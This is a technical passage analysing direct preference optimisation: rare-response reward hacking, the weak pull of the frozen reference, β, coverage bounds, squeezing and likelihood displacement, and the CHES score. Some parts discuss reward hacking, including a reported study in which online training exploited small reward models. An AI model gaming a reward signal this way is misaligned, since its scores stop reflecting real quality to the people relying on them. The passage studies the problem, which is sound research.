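Responses that appear in the data, but only rarely, can also cause trouble. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two types of reward hacking that result. In Type I, a poor but rare response wins a comparison by chance, and the policy gives it far too much probability. In Type II, a good but rare response loses by chance, and the policy gives it far too little, which can make a good starting model worse.

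Under the Bradley–Terry model, a worse response often wins a comparison by luck. If response A has a true reward of 1 and response C has a reward of 0, a labeller still prefers C with probability σ(−1), or 27%. Suppose the data compare A with other responses many times, but C appears in only one comparison, which it won against A. C's score then appears in only one term of the loss, and that term always falls as C's score rises. More comparisons among the other responses do not push C's score back down.

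Rashidinejad and Tian prove that both types occur in problems with three responses and rewards between 0 and 1. They restrict the policy's logits to the range from 0 to 1, which keeps each response's probability between 0.155 and 0.576. In their Type I example, more than half of the data covers the best responses, but with a probability of at least 1/(e(1 + e)), about 10%, the policy's average reward ends up more than 0.15 below the best achievable. This is a large shortfall, since the average rewards of any two policies in this class differ by at most 0.42. In their Type II example, the model starts out as the best policy in the class, and with the same probability its average reward falls by more than 0.1.

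The 10% is the product of 27% and 1/e. The factor 1/e is approximately the probability that a comparison expected to appear once in the data appears exactly once, so the bound is consistent with an explanation based on a single unlucky label.

These failures do not depend on an optimum at infinity, because they occur even when the logits are bounded and no margin can grow without limit. The Type I result also covers IPO, whose target margin is finite. IPO limits how far the policy follows a label, but it does so equally for correct and incorrect labels.

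### How far this applies to language models

Corollary 1 lists the policies that minimise the loss but not which of them training will reach. Under the corollary's assumptions, gradient descent reaches a good one. With one logit per response, each step raises the logit of y_w, lowers that of y_l by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. Starting from the reference in the example by Asadi and colleagues, training meets the line at 0.061 for y_w and 0.003 for y_l. The preferred response has become three times as likely, and the total probability of all other responses has dropped from 0.97 to 0.936. With hard labels and unlimited training, the probability of y_w would approach 1. A policy with separate parameters for each response thus ends up over-concentrated on preferred responses, and the gibberish policy, although optimal, is far from the path that training takes.

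Rashidinejad and Tian make a related criticism of earlier proofs that DPO fails. They object that the proof by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues relies on unbounded rewards, and that another proof changes parameters for which there are no samples, which gradient-based training would not do.

A neural network, however, changes the probabilities of responses it has no samples of, because all responses share its weights, as in the bag-of-words model. Xu and colleagues tested small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, with preference data covering only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. With separate logits and a uniform starting policy, plain gradient descent can never raise the probability of an unseen response, so shared weights are the likely cause if the reference was close to uniform. The reward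 model made similar mistakes, but PPO with its KL penalty reduced their effect.

Rafailov and colleagues tested a setting slightly closer to language, using a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step. They fine-tuned it on the preferred sequence and then trained it on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, all moved substantial probability to some sequences outside the pair, while the sequences in the pair became less likely. We would expect this of IPO if its finite target margin fixes only the gap between the two sequences' log-ratios, and not how likely each sequence is. Both experiments are tiny, though. They show that training with shared weights can lead to a bad solution, but not how often this happens in a large model.

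Shared weights can also reduce the effect of wrong labels. In text, nearly every response occurs only once, so by a simple count all of them are poorly covered, and any of them could have a wrong label. But if the network treats similar responses alike, a thousand labels on similar pairs work somewhat like a thousand labels on the same pair. Chance wins and losses then partly cancel, and the network may learn something closer to 80% agreement than to certainty. The danger that Rashidinejad and Tian describe is greatest for kinds of response that are rare in the data.

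Early stopping ends ordinary runs long before any margin is close to infinite, but the margin can still overshoot the value that fits the data. For a single pair with its own parameters, the number of small, equal-sized steps needed to reach a given z (β times the margin) is proportional to e^z + z − 1. Reaching z = 5 therefore takes 18 times as many steps as reaching z = 2, and z = 10 takes about 2,600 times as many. Overshooting takes far fewer extra steps. At β = 0.1, a margin of 13.9 fits 80% agreement, and about twice as many steps raise it to 20.

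Stopping early does not determine the level. A run that ends at a finite margin ends somewhere on a line like the one in the example, as Asadi and colleagues note for ordinary hard labels. Choosing one stopping point for a whole data set is also difficult. In the bag-of-words model, Fisch and colleagues found that the preferred response's probability falls faster when the two responses in a pair are similar, so a run short enough to protect those pairs may underfit pairs whose responses differ more.

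Many of the summarisation runs by Rafailov and colleagues began to decline before the model had seen any pair more than once. Repeatedly fitting the same label therefore cannot explain the decline, and the updates must have been spreading through the shared weights. This suggests that the spreading matters more in practice than the repeated fitting.

Their comparison of loss functions supports the same conclusion. At the same β, IPO generally stayed closer to the reference than DPO and declined less, and the 6.9-billion-parameter IPO model hardly declined at all. Like IPO, SLiC has no runaway margin, because its loss is flat once the margin passes a threshold, yet it performed about as well as DPO and declined in much the same way. This weakens the case, which the IPO results alone would support, that the runaway margin causes much of the decline.

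## Why the frozen reference does not hold the policy in place

In RLHF, the KL penalty lowers the policy's score when it produces text that the reference would rarely produce. DPO comes from the same objective and includes the reference in its loss, but this does not reliably keep the policy close to the reference. In the 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues, many runs moved so far from the reference that their summaries got worse.

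### One number per pair

Grouping the terms of the margin by model gives

margin = [log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)] − c

c = log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)

The reference never changes, so c is a constant for each pair. A developer can compute it before training and then delete the reference model. Liu and colleagues trained on about 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, so their loss used only about 64,000 numbers from a reference with 7 billion parameters. c depends only on the ratio of the probabilities the reference gives the two responses, not on their size. It is 0 whether the reference gives each response a probability of 0.45 or one in a billion.

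The gradient, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in the original DPO paper, shows where this constant acts. For one pair,

gradient of the loss = −w · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

w = β · σ(−β × margin)

Here ∇ is the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so it raises log π(y_w|x) relative to log π(y_l|x). The bracket contains only the policy. The reference affects w, the pair's weight, which sets the size of the update. With β at 0.1, w is 0.088 at a margin of −20, 0.050 at 0, 0.012 at 20 and 0.0018 at 40.

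Because w is always positive, the reference can shrink a pair's gradient but never reverse it. A KL penalty can reverse the gradient, because beyond some distance the penalty grows faster than the reward and the gradient points back towards the reference. The reference does have some influence on the direction of a whole DPO training step, because each step adds up the gradients of many pairs and w determines how much each pair counts.

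Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without the weight w could make the model degenerate. Removing w also removes the reference from the gradient, so any stabilising effect of the reference has to come through w.

Progress slows in DPO because w shrinks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead attributes the slowdown to a KL penalty of β log(π/π_ref) that grows as the policy improves, until it dominates the loss and prevents further progress. The DPO loss has no such term.

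The constant c is a useful baseline. The log-probabilities of two long responses can differ by tens of nats for reasons unrelated to quality, such as length. Without c, pairs that started with a large difference in the right direction would have almost no weight. Subtracting c starts every pair at a margin of 0. When Liu and colleagues removed the reference from the loss, their Mistral model's best AlpacaEval 2 score was 12.8, compared with 16.3 for DPO, and its responses averaged 745 tokens instead of 359. They conclude that the KL constraint from the reference stabilises the model, but the baseline explanation fits the result equally well.

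Because the margin is measured against the reference, it can also be positive while the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. If the reference favours the rejected response by 30 nats, a margin of 20 nats still leaves the policy favouring it by 10. After DPO at β = 0.1, the Mistral model's implicit reward ranked 71.8% of validation pairs correctly, but its probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly, up from 43.5% before training.

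### Two policies with the same loss

For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, one preferred, one rejected and one unseen. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and β is 0.1.

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen | Margin | Loss | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Mostly preferred | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 4.61 | 0.489 | 0.58 |
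| Mostly unseen | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 4.61 | 0.489 | 2.23 |

In both of the last two rows, the preferred response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, so the margin and the loss are the same. But the mostly-unseen policy, which produces the unseen response 99% of the time, is almost four times as far from the reference in reverse KL. Reverse KL is an average over the policy's own outputs, and the DPO loss contains no such average.

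When each response has its own logit, the gradient is also the same for both policies. It pushes the logits of the two compared responses apart by 0.039 each. Training these separate logits from the reference would lead to a good policy, as in the example by Asadi and colleagues. At the same margin, its probabilities would be 0.969, 0.010 and 0.022. Training could reach the mostly-unseen policy only if the responses shared parameters.

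The mostly-unseen policy is an exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective for its own implicit reward, so DPO's derivation does not rule it out. That reward is −0.38 for the preferred response, −0.84 for the rejected one and +0.23 for the unseen one. Under these scores, the average reward minus β · KL is 0 for the mostly-unseen policy, −0.39 for the mostly-preferred policy and −0.53 for the reference. The unseen response has the highest score, and the reward gained by producing it more often outweighs the KL penalty. No comparison supports or contradicts that score.

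Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the same holds for every policy, and for a broad family of divergence penalties besides KL. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes the KL constraint as implicit in the loss, which is true in this sense. But the constraint does not limit how far the policy can move, because the reward changes along with the policy.

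### What β changes

With a fixed reward, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective depends on β and approaches the reference as β grows. In the DPO loss, β only multiplies the margin, so the last two policies in the table have equal losses at every β. A larger β reduces the margin needed for a given loss, but it does not keep probability away from the unseen response. At β = 10, a margin of 0.046 is enough for a loss of 0.489, and a policy with probabilities of 0.0051, 0.0049 and 0.99 achieves it.

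When one response always wins, β affects how fast training approaches a degenerate solution, but Fisch and colleagues point out that it does not affect where that solution lies. When labellers disagree, β affects the best margin. If 80% of them agree, the best margin is 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 2.8 at β = 0.5. β does not determine how probable the two responses are in either case.

Real runs stop early, which makes β important in practice. Suppose each step of plain gradient descent raises a pair's margin by exactly w. After 100 steps the margin is 4.4 at β = 0.1 and 6.3 at β = 0.5, but after 10,000 steps it is 46 at β = 0.1 and 16 at β = 0.5. A larger β makes the early steps bigger but makes w shrink sooner. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each gradient by its recent size, largely cancel the early increase. In a finite run, therefore, a small β usually lets the policy drift further.

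The useful range of β can be narrow, and it differs between models. Liu and colleagues also trained Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 8.5 on AlpacaEval 2 before DPO. At β = 0.02, its score rose to 10.5. At β = 0.01, the best value for the Mistral model, it scored 7.9, lower than before DPO. At β = 0.005, its output was degenerate. They chose each checkpoint by its loss on held-out pairs, so they may not have picked the best model at each β.

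### Which responses the reference has to cover

DPO has a performance guarantee, but the conditions are demanding. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that the policy comes close to the optimum of the KL-penalised objective if two conditions hold. The first is global coverage, which requires π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) to be at most some constant C for every prompt, every response and every policy that training could produce. The second is that the implicit reward must be close to the true reward on average over the reference's own responses. If the mean squared error over those responses is ε, the policy's shortfall is at most proportional to C√ε.

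In the three-response example, C is 10 because a policy could put all its probability on the unseen response, which has a reference probability of 0.10. So coverage holds, but a single comparison does not guarantee an accurate implicit reward. More data would help because, if both responses in every pair came from the reference, 19% of pairs would include the currently unseen response, and the loss would depend on its score.

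There are roughly 10⁹⁰ possible text responses of 20 tokens, so the reference gives at least one of them a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰ or less. If training could produce a policy that always gives that response, C would be at least 10⁹⁰, and the bound would guarantee something useful only if ε were around 10⁻¹⁸⁰ or smaller. Shared parameters restrict which policies training can produce, but nobody knows by how much.

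Song and colleagues also prove that global coverage is necessary, with an example in which the reference never produces one of three responses. If the implicit rewards of the other two are both too low by δ, their probabilities shrink by a factor of e^(−δ/β), and the uncovered response gets the rest. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 gives that response 10% of the probability, and an error of 0.1 gives it 63%. Because both rewards are off by the same amount, the margin between them does not change, and neither does the loss.

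The policy's reverse KL is infinite in this example because the reference gives the uncovered response a probability of exactly zero. A softmax never assigns exactly zero, but if the reference probability were 10⁻²⁰ and the policy gave the response 63%, that response alone would add about 29 nats to the reverse KL without raising the DPO loss. Song and colleagues describe DPO's KL regularisation as enforced only under the data distribution. Even this overstates the regularisation, since lowering both log-ratios of a pair equally leaves the loss unchanged.

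Huang and colleagues measure coverage less strictly, by averaging π/π_ref over a policy's outputs. In the three-response example, this average is 1.9 for the mostly-preferred policy and 9.8 for the mostly-unseen one. DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce, while the guarantees for the most robust offline methods depend only on the coverage of the good policy one hopes to match. DPO can therefore fail even when a good, well-covered policy exists.

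### A penalty on the policy's own outputs

Online RLHF generates responses from the current policy and subtracts β times the log-ratio from each one's reward. If PPO reached the mostly-unseen policy, 99% of its samples would be the unseen response, and this penalty would reduce the reward of each by 0.23. That policy would be optimal only if the reward model scored the unseen response 0.61 higher than the preferred one.

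Song and colleagues prove that RLHF needs coverage only of policies within a certain reverse KL of the reference. An optimal RLHF policy must score at least as high as the reference on the penalised objective, and the reference has zero penalty. If all reward scores lie between −R and R, the policy's reward can exceed the reference's by at most 2R, so its reverse KL is at most 2R/β.

This bound depends on the limit on scores as well as on the sampling. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with unlimited scores could fail the same way DPO does. They defend assuming a limit because developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, whereas DPO's log-ratios have no natural limit.

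The bound is also loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it allows a reverse KL of 20, far more than the mostly-unseen policy's 2.23. Song and colleagues note that a policy within such a limit can still make some responses exponentially more likely than the reference does. At a KL of 20, a response that the policy gives probability 0.5 could be about e⁴⁰ times as likely as under the reference.

Song and colleagues directly tested the effect of the missing penalty by adding it to DPO. They sampled from the policy during training and penalised its reverse KL from the reference. After one epoch on Reddit summaries, reverse KL was 27.1 with the penalty and 44.9 without it for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, and 49.0 and 69.0 for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The preference pairs were the same in both cases, so the DPO loss alone had left the policy free to move further from the reference.

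A penalty on sampled outputs does not help much if the reward model is badly wrong. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four responses and n preference pairs. Both responses in each pair are sampled from the reference. For n = 100, the probabilities and rewards are as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a₁ | 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
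| a₂ | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | 0.490 | 0 | 0 |

There is about a 13% chance that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in any of the 100 pairs. The two reward functions then fit the data equally well, so the learner may pick the mistaken one. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the mistaken reward gives a₂ 60% of the probability and a₀ 40%. That policy's average true reward is 0.20, compared with 0.26 for the reference and 0.50 for a policy that always answers a₀.

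DPO and RLHF produce exactly the same policy here because both start from the same mistaken reward and the same formula for the optimum. RLHF correctly computes a KL of 2.75, but multiplying it by β gives a penalty of 0.27, too small to offset a₂'s apparent reward. KL grows only with the logarithm of π/π_ref, so making a₂ over 100 times more likely adds little to the penalty. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself.

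A larger β would help in this example. At β = 0.2, the average true reward rises to 0.42, because a₂ gets only 10% of the probability. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every β.

Developers sometimes follow DPO with online training. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a larger β in the DPO stage made reward hacking worse during this later training, although a large β might seem a safe preparation. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then trained each version online against three small reward models on school mathematics problems. Their damage measure adds up how far the reward models' score exceeded the trained model's accuracy, with each taken relative to its starting value. It was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 respectively.

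Three runs are too few to establish a trend, since chance alone would put them in this order one time in six. The KL penalty in the online stage also scaled with β, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of DPO. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the damage to a loss of entropy (variety in the model's output) at high β. But the three models had almost the same entropy after DPO, between 0.81 and 0.82, and entropy rises with β in the paper's appendix proof. The experiment therefore gives no good reason either to avoid a large β or to treat one as a safeguard.

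### Using a different reference or moving it

The reference doesn't have to be a copy of the starting model. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as the reference, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The comparison uses the best AlpacaEval 2 scores over all the values of β they tried.

| Model trained | Before DPO | Own copy as reference | Mistral-v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
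|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

A different reference changes c, so pairs no longer start at a margin of 0. Suppose the reference is a stronger model that gives y_w a log-probability 30 nats higher than y_l, while the policy starts by giving them equal probability. The margin then starts at −30, and the pair's weight stays high until the policy also gives y_w a much higher probability than y_l. The policy can therefore learn some of the stronger model's rankings pair by pair.

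Llama 3 and Tulu 2 divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities cannot be compared token by token. Llama 3 can still give a small improvement because the loss needs only c, which depends on the probabilities of whole responses. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps when it is similar to the model in training, for example when both come from the same model family. Four combinations on one benchmark are not enough to test this properly.

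Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, updated the reference during training instead. Their soft update blends a fraction α of the policy's parameters into the reference at every step. Their hard update replaces the reference with a copy of the policy every τ steps, which returns every margin to 0 and every weight to β/2. For a pair at a margin of 20 with β at 0.1, the weight rises from 0.012 to 0.05, so a pair that had nearly stopped affecting the policy again has a strong effect on it.

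These updates to the reference raised DPO's win rate by 8.4% for a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, and by up to 9.5 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on general benchmarks. GPT-4 also rated the responses higher at the same KL from the starting model. If DPO worked well because the reference kept the policy near its starting point, the updates should have made results worse. Xu and colleagues likewise list a reference that follows a moving average of the policy among the main factors in PPO's best results, even though PPO has a real KL penalty.

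The reason is less clear. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the loss flattens as the margin grows, which makes it hard for a model to recover when its training responses are losing probability, and that updating the reference restores the curvature. They tested this on the toy problem from the 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues. Averaged over 100 runs, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while both kinds of update lowered the probability of those sequences and raised that of the preferred one.

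The original toy problem had only one preference pair. With one pair and small steps of plain gradient descent, changing the reference affects the speed of training but not its path, because the gradient's direction does not depend on the reference. If Gorbatovski and colleagues kept that design, the difference between their runs must come from how far each had gone along the path, from large steps or from the optimiser. With many pairs, updating the reference can also change the path, by restoring weight to pairs that already have large margins.

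## How gradient descent moves probability away from both responses

A policy that almost never produces the preferred response can have the same DPO loss as one that almost always does. This does not explain why training would make the preferred response less likely, since gradient descent makes it more likely when every response has its own logit. The cause must be how a gradient step changes a model whose predictions share parameters.

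For each pair, one half of the gradient descent update pushes log π(y_w|x) up and the other pushes log π(y_l|x) down. The pair's weight w multiplies both halves, but they affect the probabilities very differently.

### The raising half and the lowering half

At a given position in a response, the policy gives each token i a probability p_i. A gradient step that raises the log-probability of token t adds a multiple of 1 − p_t to that token's logit and subtracts the same multiple of p_i from the logit of every other token i. A step that lowers the log-probability of token t does the reverse. In both cases, the less likely token t is, the more its logit changes.

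As training goes on, the update that raises the preferred token's probability shrinks, while the update that lowers the rejected token's probability grows toward its maximum. At equal weight, the logits move about ten times as much for a rejected token whose probability has fallen to 0.01 as for a preferred token whose probability has reached 0.9.

Only the weight w limits the half of the gradient that lowers the rejected response's probability, and w depends on the margin rather than on how probable that response is. A rejected response that is already extremely unlikely under the reference model still starts at a margin of 0, with full weight. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes much of the problem to such "easy negatives", whose gradient DPO's weighting often suppresses too little.

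The 3D-properties analysis of DPO derives a more extreme imbalance. The three Ds are a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, a degradation into merely suppressing them, and a dispersion of probability to unseen responses. The analysis differentiates the loss with respect to the two probabilities, which gives −w/π(y_w|x) and w/π(y_l|x). The derivative for the rejected response grows without limit as that response becomes less likely. But training changes logits rather than probabilities directly, and the softmax multiplies a token's derivative by that token's probability, which cancels the division. The term that lowers the rejected response's probability does come to dominate, but its effect on the logits stays bounded.

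### Where the probability goes

Suppose the policy is choosing among four tokens, A, B, C and D, and D is the rejected one. A step that lowers D's probability raises the logits of A, B and C by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.099, and lowers D's logit by 0.999. The step is exaggerated here to make its effect visible. The table also gives the results of lowering A instead, and of raising C while lowering D.

| Token | Before | Lower D | Lower A | Raise C, lower D |
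|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.799 | 0.594 | 0.599 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 | 0.171 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.062 | 0.125 | 0.230 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 | 0.0003 |

D had a probability of only 0.001, yet lowering it raises A's probability by almost 0.1. Nearly all of that increase comes from B and C, which were not in the training example. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect, a name from earlier work with Danica Sutherland. The lowered token always loses probability, and the most likely of the other tokens always gains.

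The cause is the denominator of the softmax, which is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. A larger denominator makes D less likely, and the denominator grows fastest when the largest logit rises. Gradient descent therefore raises the logit of each token other than D in proportion to that token's current probability.

When a small training step lowers the probability of token l, another token i gains probability exactly when p_i + p_l is larger than the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, which is 0.54 in the example. Lowering D therefore raises only A, while lowering A raises every other token, because A's own probability of 0.70 already exceeds 0.54. If all tokens are equally likely, the lost probability spreads evenly over the other tokens.

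The damage therefore depends on the rejected token's initial probability, and is worst when that probability is low and the policy's distribution has a sharp peak elsewhere. Ren argues that this is common when the responses in a data set come from people or other models, and that rejected responses written by the policy itself cause less squeezing because they start with higher probability.

Luo and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of curvature. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, follow the residual, the list of differences between the policy's probabilities and a target that gives the training token 1 and every other token 0. After one small step, the residual g becomes approximately

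(I − η · ‖h‖² · H) · g

where I is the identity matrix, h is the model's internal vector for the text so far, η is the step size and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. For a raising step η is positive, and the residual shrinks fastest in the directions where H is largest. For a lowering step η is negative, and the residual grows fastest in those directions.

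In the four-token example, the largest eigenvalue of H is 0.33, and its direction raises A and lowers B and C. The smallest of the three non-zero eigenvalues is 0.0013, and its direction mainly involves D. As the table shows, a step meant to lower D therefore changes the residual most by moving A away from B and C.

Luo and colleagues reproduced the effect with a small three-class classifier. They first trained it to predict class 0, then lowered the probability of class 1. Class 2 also lost probability, and only class 0 gained. They call the expansion along high-curvature directions the root cause of squeezing, but it is better seen as a more detailed description of squeezing, because H depends only on the probabilities and a peaked distribution produces both the curvature and the squeezing.

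### The preferred token can cancel the squeeze

Each DPO update combines a step that raises one response with a step that lowers another. The last column of the table shows the combined update when C is preferred to D. The raising step subtracts p_i from the other logits and the lowering step adds it back, so only the logits of C and D change, with C's rising by as much as D's falls. C's probability more than doubles, while A's falls even though its logit doesn't change.

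*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves that the preferred response never becomes less likely under DPO in the setting where the squeezing effect was first analysed, with single-token responses and a fixed internal vector for the prompt. For a small step, the log-probability of the preferred token rises in proportion to 1 − p_w + p_l, where p_w and p_l are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens, and this quantity is always positive. The result is a serious objection to squeezing as an explanation of displacement. The curvature account has the same weakness, because it analyses the half of the update that lowers the rejected response separately from the half that raises the preferred one.

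Ren accepts that the updates cancel but points out that this requires both tokens to follow exactly the same text. If the preferred response begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe", the first tokens are the same and their updates cancel. After that, the texts differ more and more. Training then lowers the probability of rejected tokens in contexts where it doesn't raise any preferred token to match, and the effects can add up over a long response.

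Ren sums up the difference as "positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite". Many continuations of a prompt can be acceptable, so steps that raise a token's probability raise different tokens in different examples. Steps that lower a token's probability tend to move probability to the token that is already most likely, whichever token they lower.

To test this, Ren trained a model that predicts each token only from the one before it, with 16 tokens and fixed random vectors for the contexts. The tokens in the training sequences came from a uniform distribution. Only raising the probability of sequences made the predictions flatter, whereas raising the probability of one sequence and lowering that of another of equal length made them more peaked.

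In the experiment, the distribution became peaked despite the pairing, but squeezing may not be the cause. If contexts did not influence each other, the logits for each context would change only through each token's surplus and a squeezing term. A token's surplus is how many more times it follows the context in the preferred sequence than in the rejected one. The squeezing term is proportional to how many more times the context itself occurs in the rejected sequence than in the preferred one. In random sequences, this term is negative as often as it is positive, and when negative it flattens the distribution. The surpluses push the logits apart regardless, as in the bag-of-words model, so they could produce the peaks without squeezing.

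For real data, Ren identifies three influences on a preferred response's probability. Training on the response itself raises it strongly. Training on the rejected response in the same pair lowers it, but the more the two responses differ, the smaller this decrease is relative to the increase. The rejected responses to other prompts each lower it slightly, and over a whole data set these small effects can outweigh the direct increase. Ren expects this third influence to grow during training as the rejected responses become less likely.

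This account assumes that the raising steps from other prompts are negligible because their effects are local. When the preferred and rejected tokens are about equally likely, as they may be at the start of training, the raising and lowering halves of the gradient are similar in size, so there is little reason to count only the lowering half. The assumption becomes more plausible later, once the preferred tokens are likely and the raising half has shrunk.

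### What changes when the internal vectors move

Razin and colleagues give a different explanation, which doesn't require long responses or other training pairs. A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h. Each token z in the vocabulary has a vector W_z, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product ⟨W_z, h⟩. The squeezing analysis holds h fixed, but fine-tuning normally changes the layers that produce it.

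Those layers are too complicated to analyse directly, so Razin and colleagues treat every hidden embedding as a free parameter that gradient descent can change independently, along with the unembeddings. They also take the limit of infinitely small steps. Theorem 1, in its exact form, then gives the rate at which the log-probability of a single preferred token changes:

w · [ m − (1 − p_w + p_l) · ⟨W_w, W_l⟩ − Σ p_z · ⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩ ]

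m = (1 − p_w) · ‖W_w‖² + p_l · ‖W_l‖² + (1 − p_w + p_l) · ‖h‖²

Here W_w and W_l are the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens, and the sum runs over all other tokens. The term m is never negative and raises the preferred token's probability. The next term lowers that probability when the two unembeddings point in similar directions. The sum lowers it when other likely tokens have unembeddings aligned with W_w − W_l.

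Theorem 2 identifies the tokens that gain. The log-probability of any other token z changes at the rate

w · [ ⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩ + a constant that is the same for every z ]

Widening the gap between the two logits moves h in the direction W_w − W_l. This raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points the same way, including tokens outside the compared pair. The theorems also cover IPO and SLiC because, until training reaches the target margin, changing the loss changes only the size of w.

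In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, the unembedding of "Yes" is (1, 1), that of "No" is (−1, 1) and that of "Never" is (−2, 0). "No" is preferred to "Never", so the difference is the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never". This is (1, 1), the same vector as the unembedding of "Yes". For now, gradient descent changes only the hidden embedding, which starts at (−0.5, 2.5).

| Hidden embedding | Yes | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Margin | Loss at β = 0.1 |
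|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 2.5) | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.693 |
| (0.5, 3.5) | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.598 |
| (1.5, 4.5) | 0.952 | 0.047 | 0.0001 | 4 | 0.513 |

"Never" is further from "Yes" than "No" is, so moving away from "Never" means moving towards "Yes". The loss falls throughout, even though the model ends up answering "Yes", the opposite of the preferred "No". Razin and colleagues observed the same shift from "No" to "Yes" when they trained a real one-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never".

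Squeezing cannot explain this result, because "Yes" was not the most likely token at the start. The token gained probability because of its direction.

### When the preferred response becomes more likely

The same equations also describe successful training. If only the hidden embedding moves, the formula in Theorem 1 simplifies to

w · (1 − p_w) · ⟨W_w − V, W_w − W_l⟩

where V is the average unembedding of all tokens other than the preferred one, weighted by their probabilities. If the rejected token holds most of the remaining probability, V is close to W_l and the inner product is positive. The preferred token then takes probability from its main competitor, as one would hope. If a third token is the main competitor, the result depends on its direction.

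If the starting probabilities of "Yes" and "Never" in the example are swapped, "No" rises from 0.665 to 0.691 while "Never" is more likely than "Yes". Once "Yes" overtakes "Never", "No" starts to fall. Training on the same pair with the same loss function can therefore help at first and do harm later.

Training the unembeddings as well adds the upward term (1 − p_w + p_l) · ‖h‖². In the original example, this term is 2.76 at the start and the movement of the hidden embedding contributes −0.31, so the probability of "No" would initially rise. But the sizes of the two contributions depend on the relative lengths of the vectors. Doubling all the unembeddings and halving the hidden embedding leaves every probability unchanged, but the contributions become 0.69 and −1.24, so the probability of "No" falls immediately. Training on the same preference pair can therefore raise the probability of "No"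 in one model and lower it in another that starts with identical outputs.

Neither half of the DPO update therefore necessarily causes displacement. The preferred response tends to become more likely if the rejected one still has substantial probability and the model represents the two differently. A rejected response that is already very unlikely is a poor training example because lowering its probability concentrates the distribution around its peak and frees almost no probability for the preferred response.

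### Longer responses and the CHES score

Theorem 3 extends the analysis to responses of several tokens. Each position has its own hidden embedding, but all positions use the same unembeddings. An update at one position changes the unembeddings, and thereby the logits at another position, in proportion to the inner product of the two hidden embeddings. For two responses that begin with different tokens, the unembedding terms in the bracket of Theorem 1 now refer to those first tokens, and the later tokens of the preferred response add a further upward term. Two sums take the place of the term with ‖h‖²:

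− Σ α⁻ · ⟨h of y_w, h of y_l⟩ + Σ α⁺ · ⟨h of y_w, h of y_w⟩

The first sum runs over every pair of positions with one in the preferred response and one in the rejected response, and the second over every pair of positions in the preferred response. The coefficients α⁻ and α⁺ lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the policy's predictions at the two positions.

Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive in the models and data they examined. They therefore set all of them to 1, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

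CHES = ⟨S_w, S_l⟩ − ‖S_w‖²

where S_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the preferred response, and S_l is the same for the rejected one. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the preferred response. Computing the score requires running the model over the data once, without any training.

The score is useful as a ranking, but zero has no special meaning because the score omits the coefficients' actual values and the terms that involve unembeddings, some of which raise the preferred response's probability. If S_w and S_l have the same norm, the score cannot be positive, because the inner product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their norms. The sums also grow with the number of tokens, so the score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer. A second version reduces this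 bias by averaging over tokens instead of summing.

The bag-of-words model is an extreme case. It ignores context, so every position has the same hidden embedding. Two responses with the same number of tokens therefore have a CHES score of 0, the highest possible when their summed hidden embeddings have equal norms.

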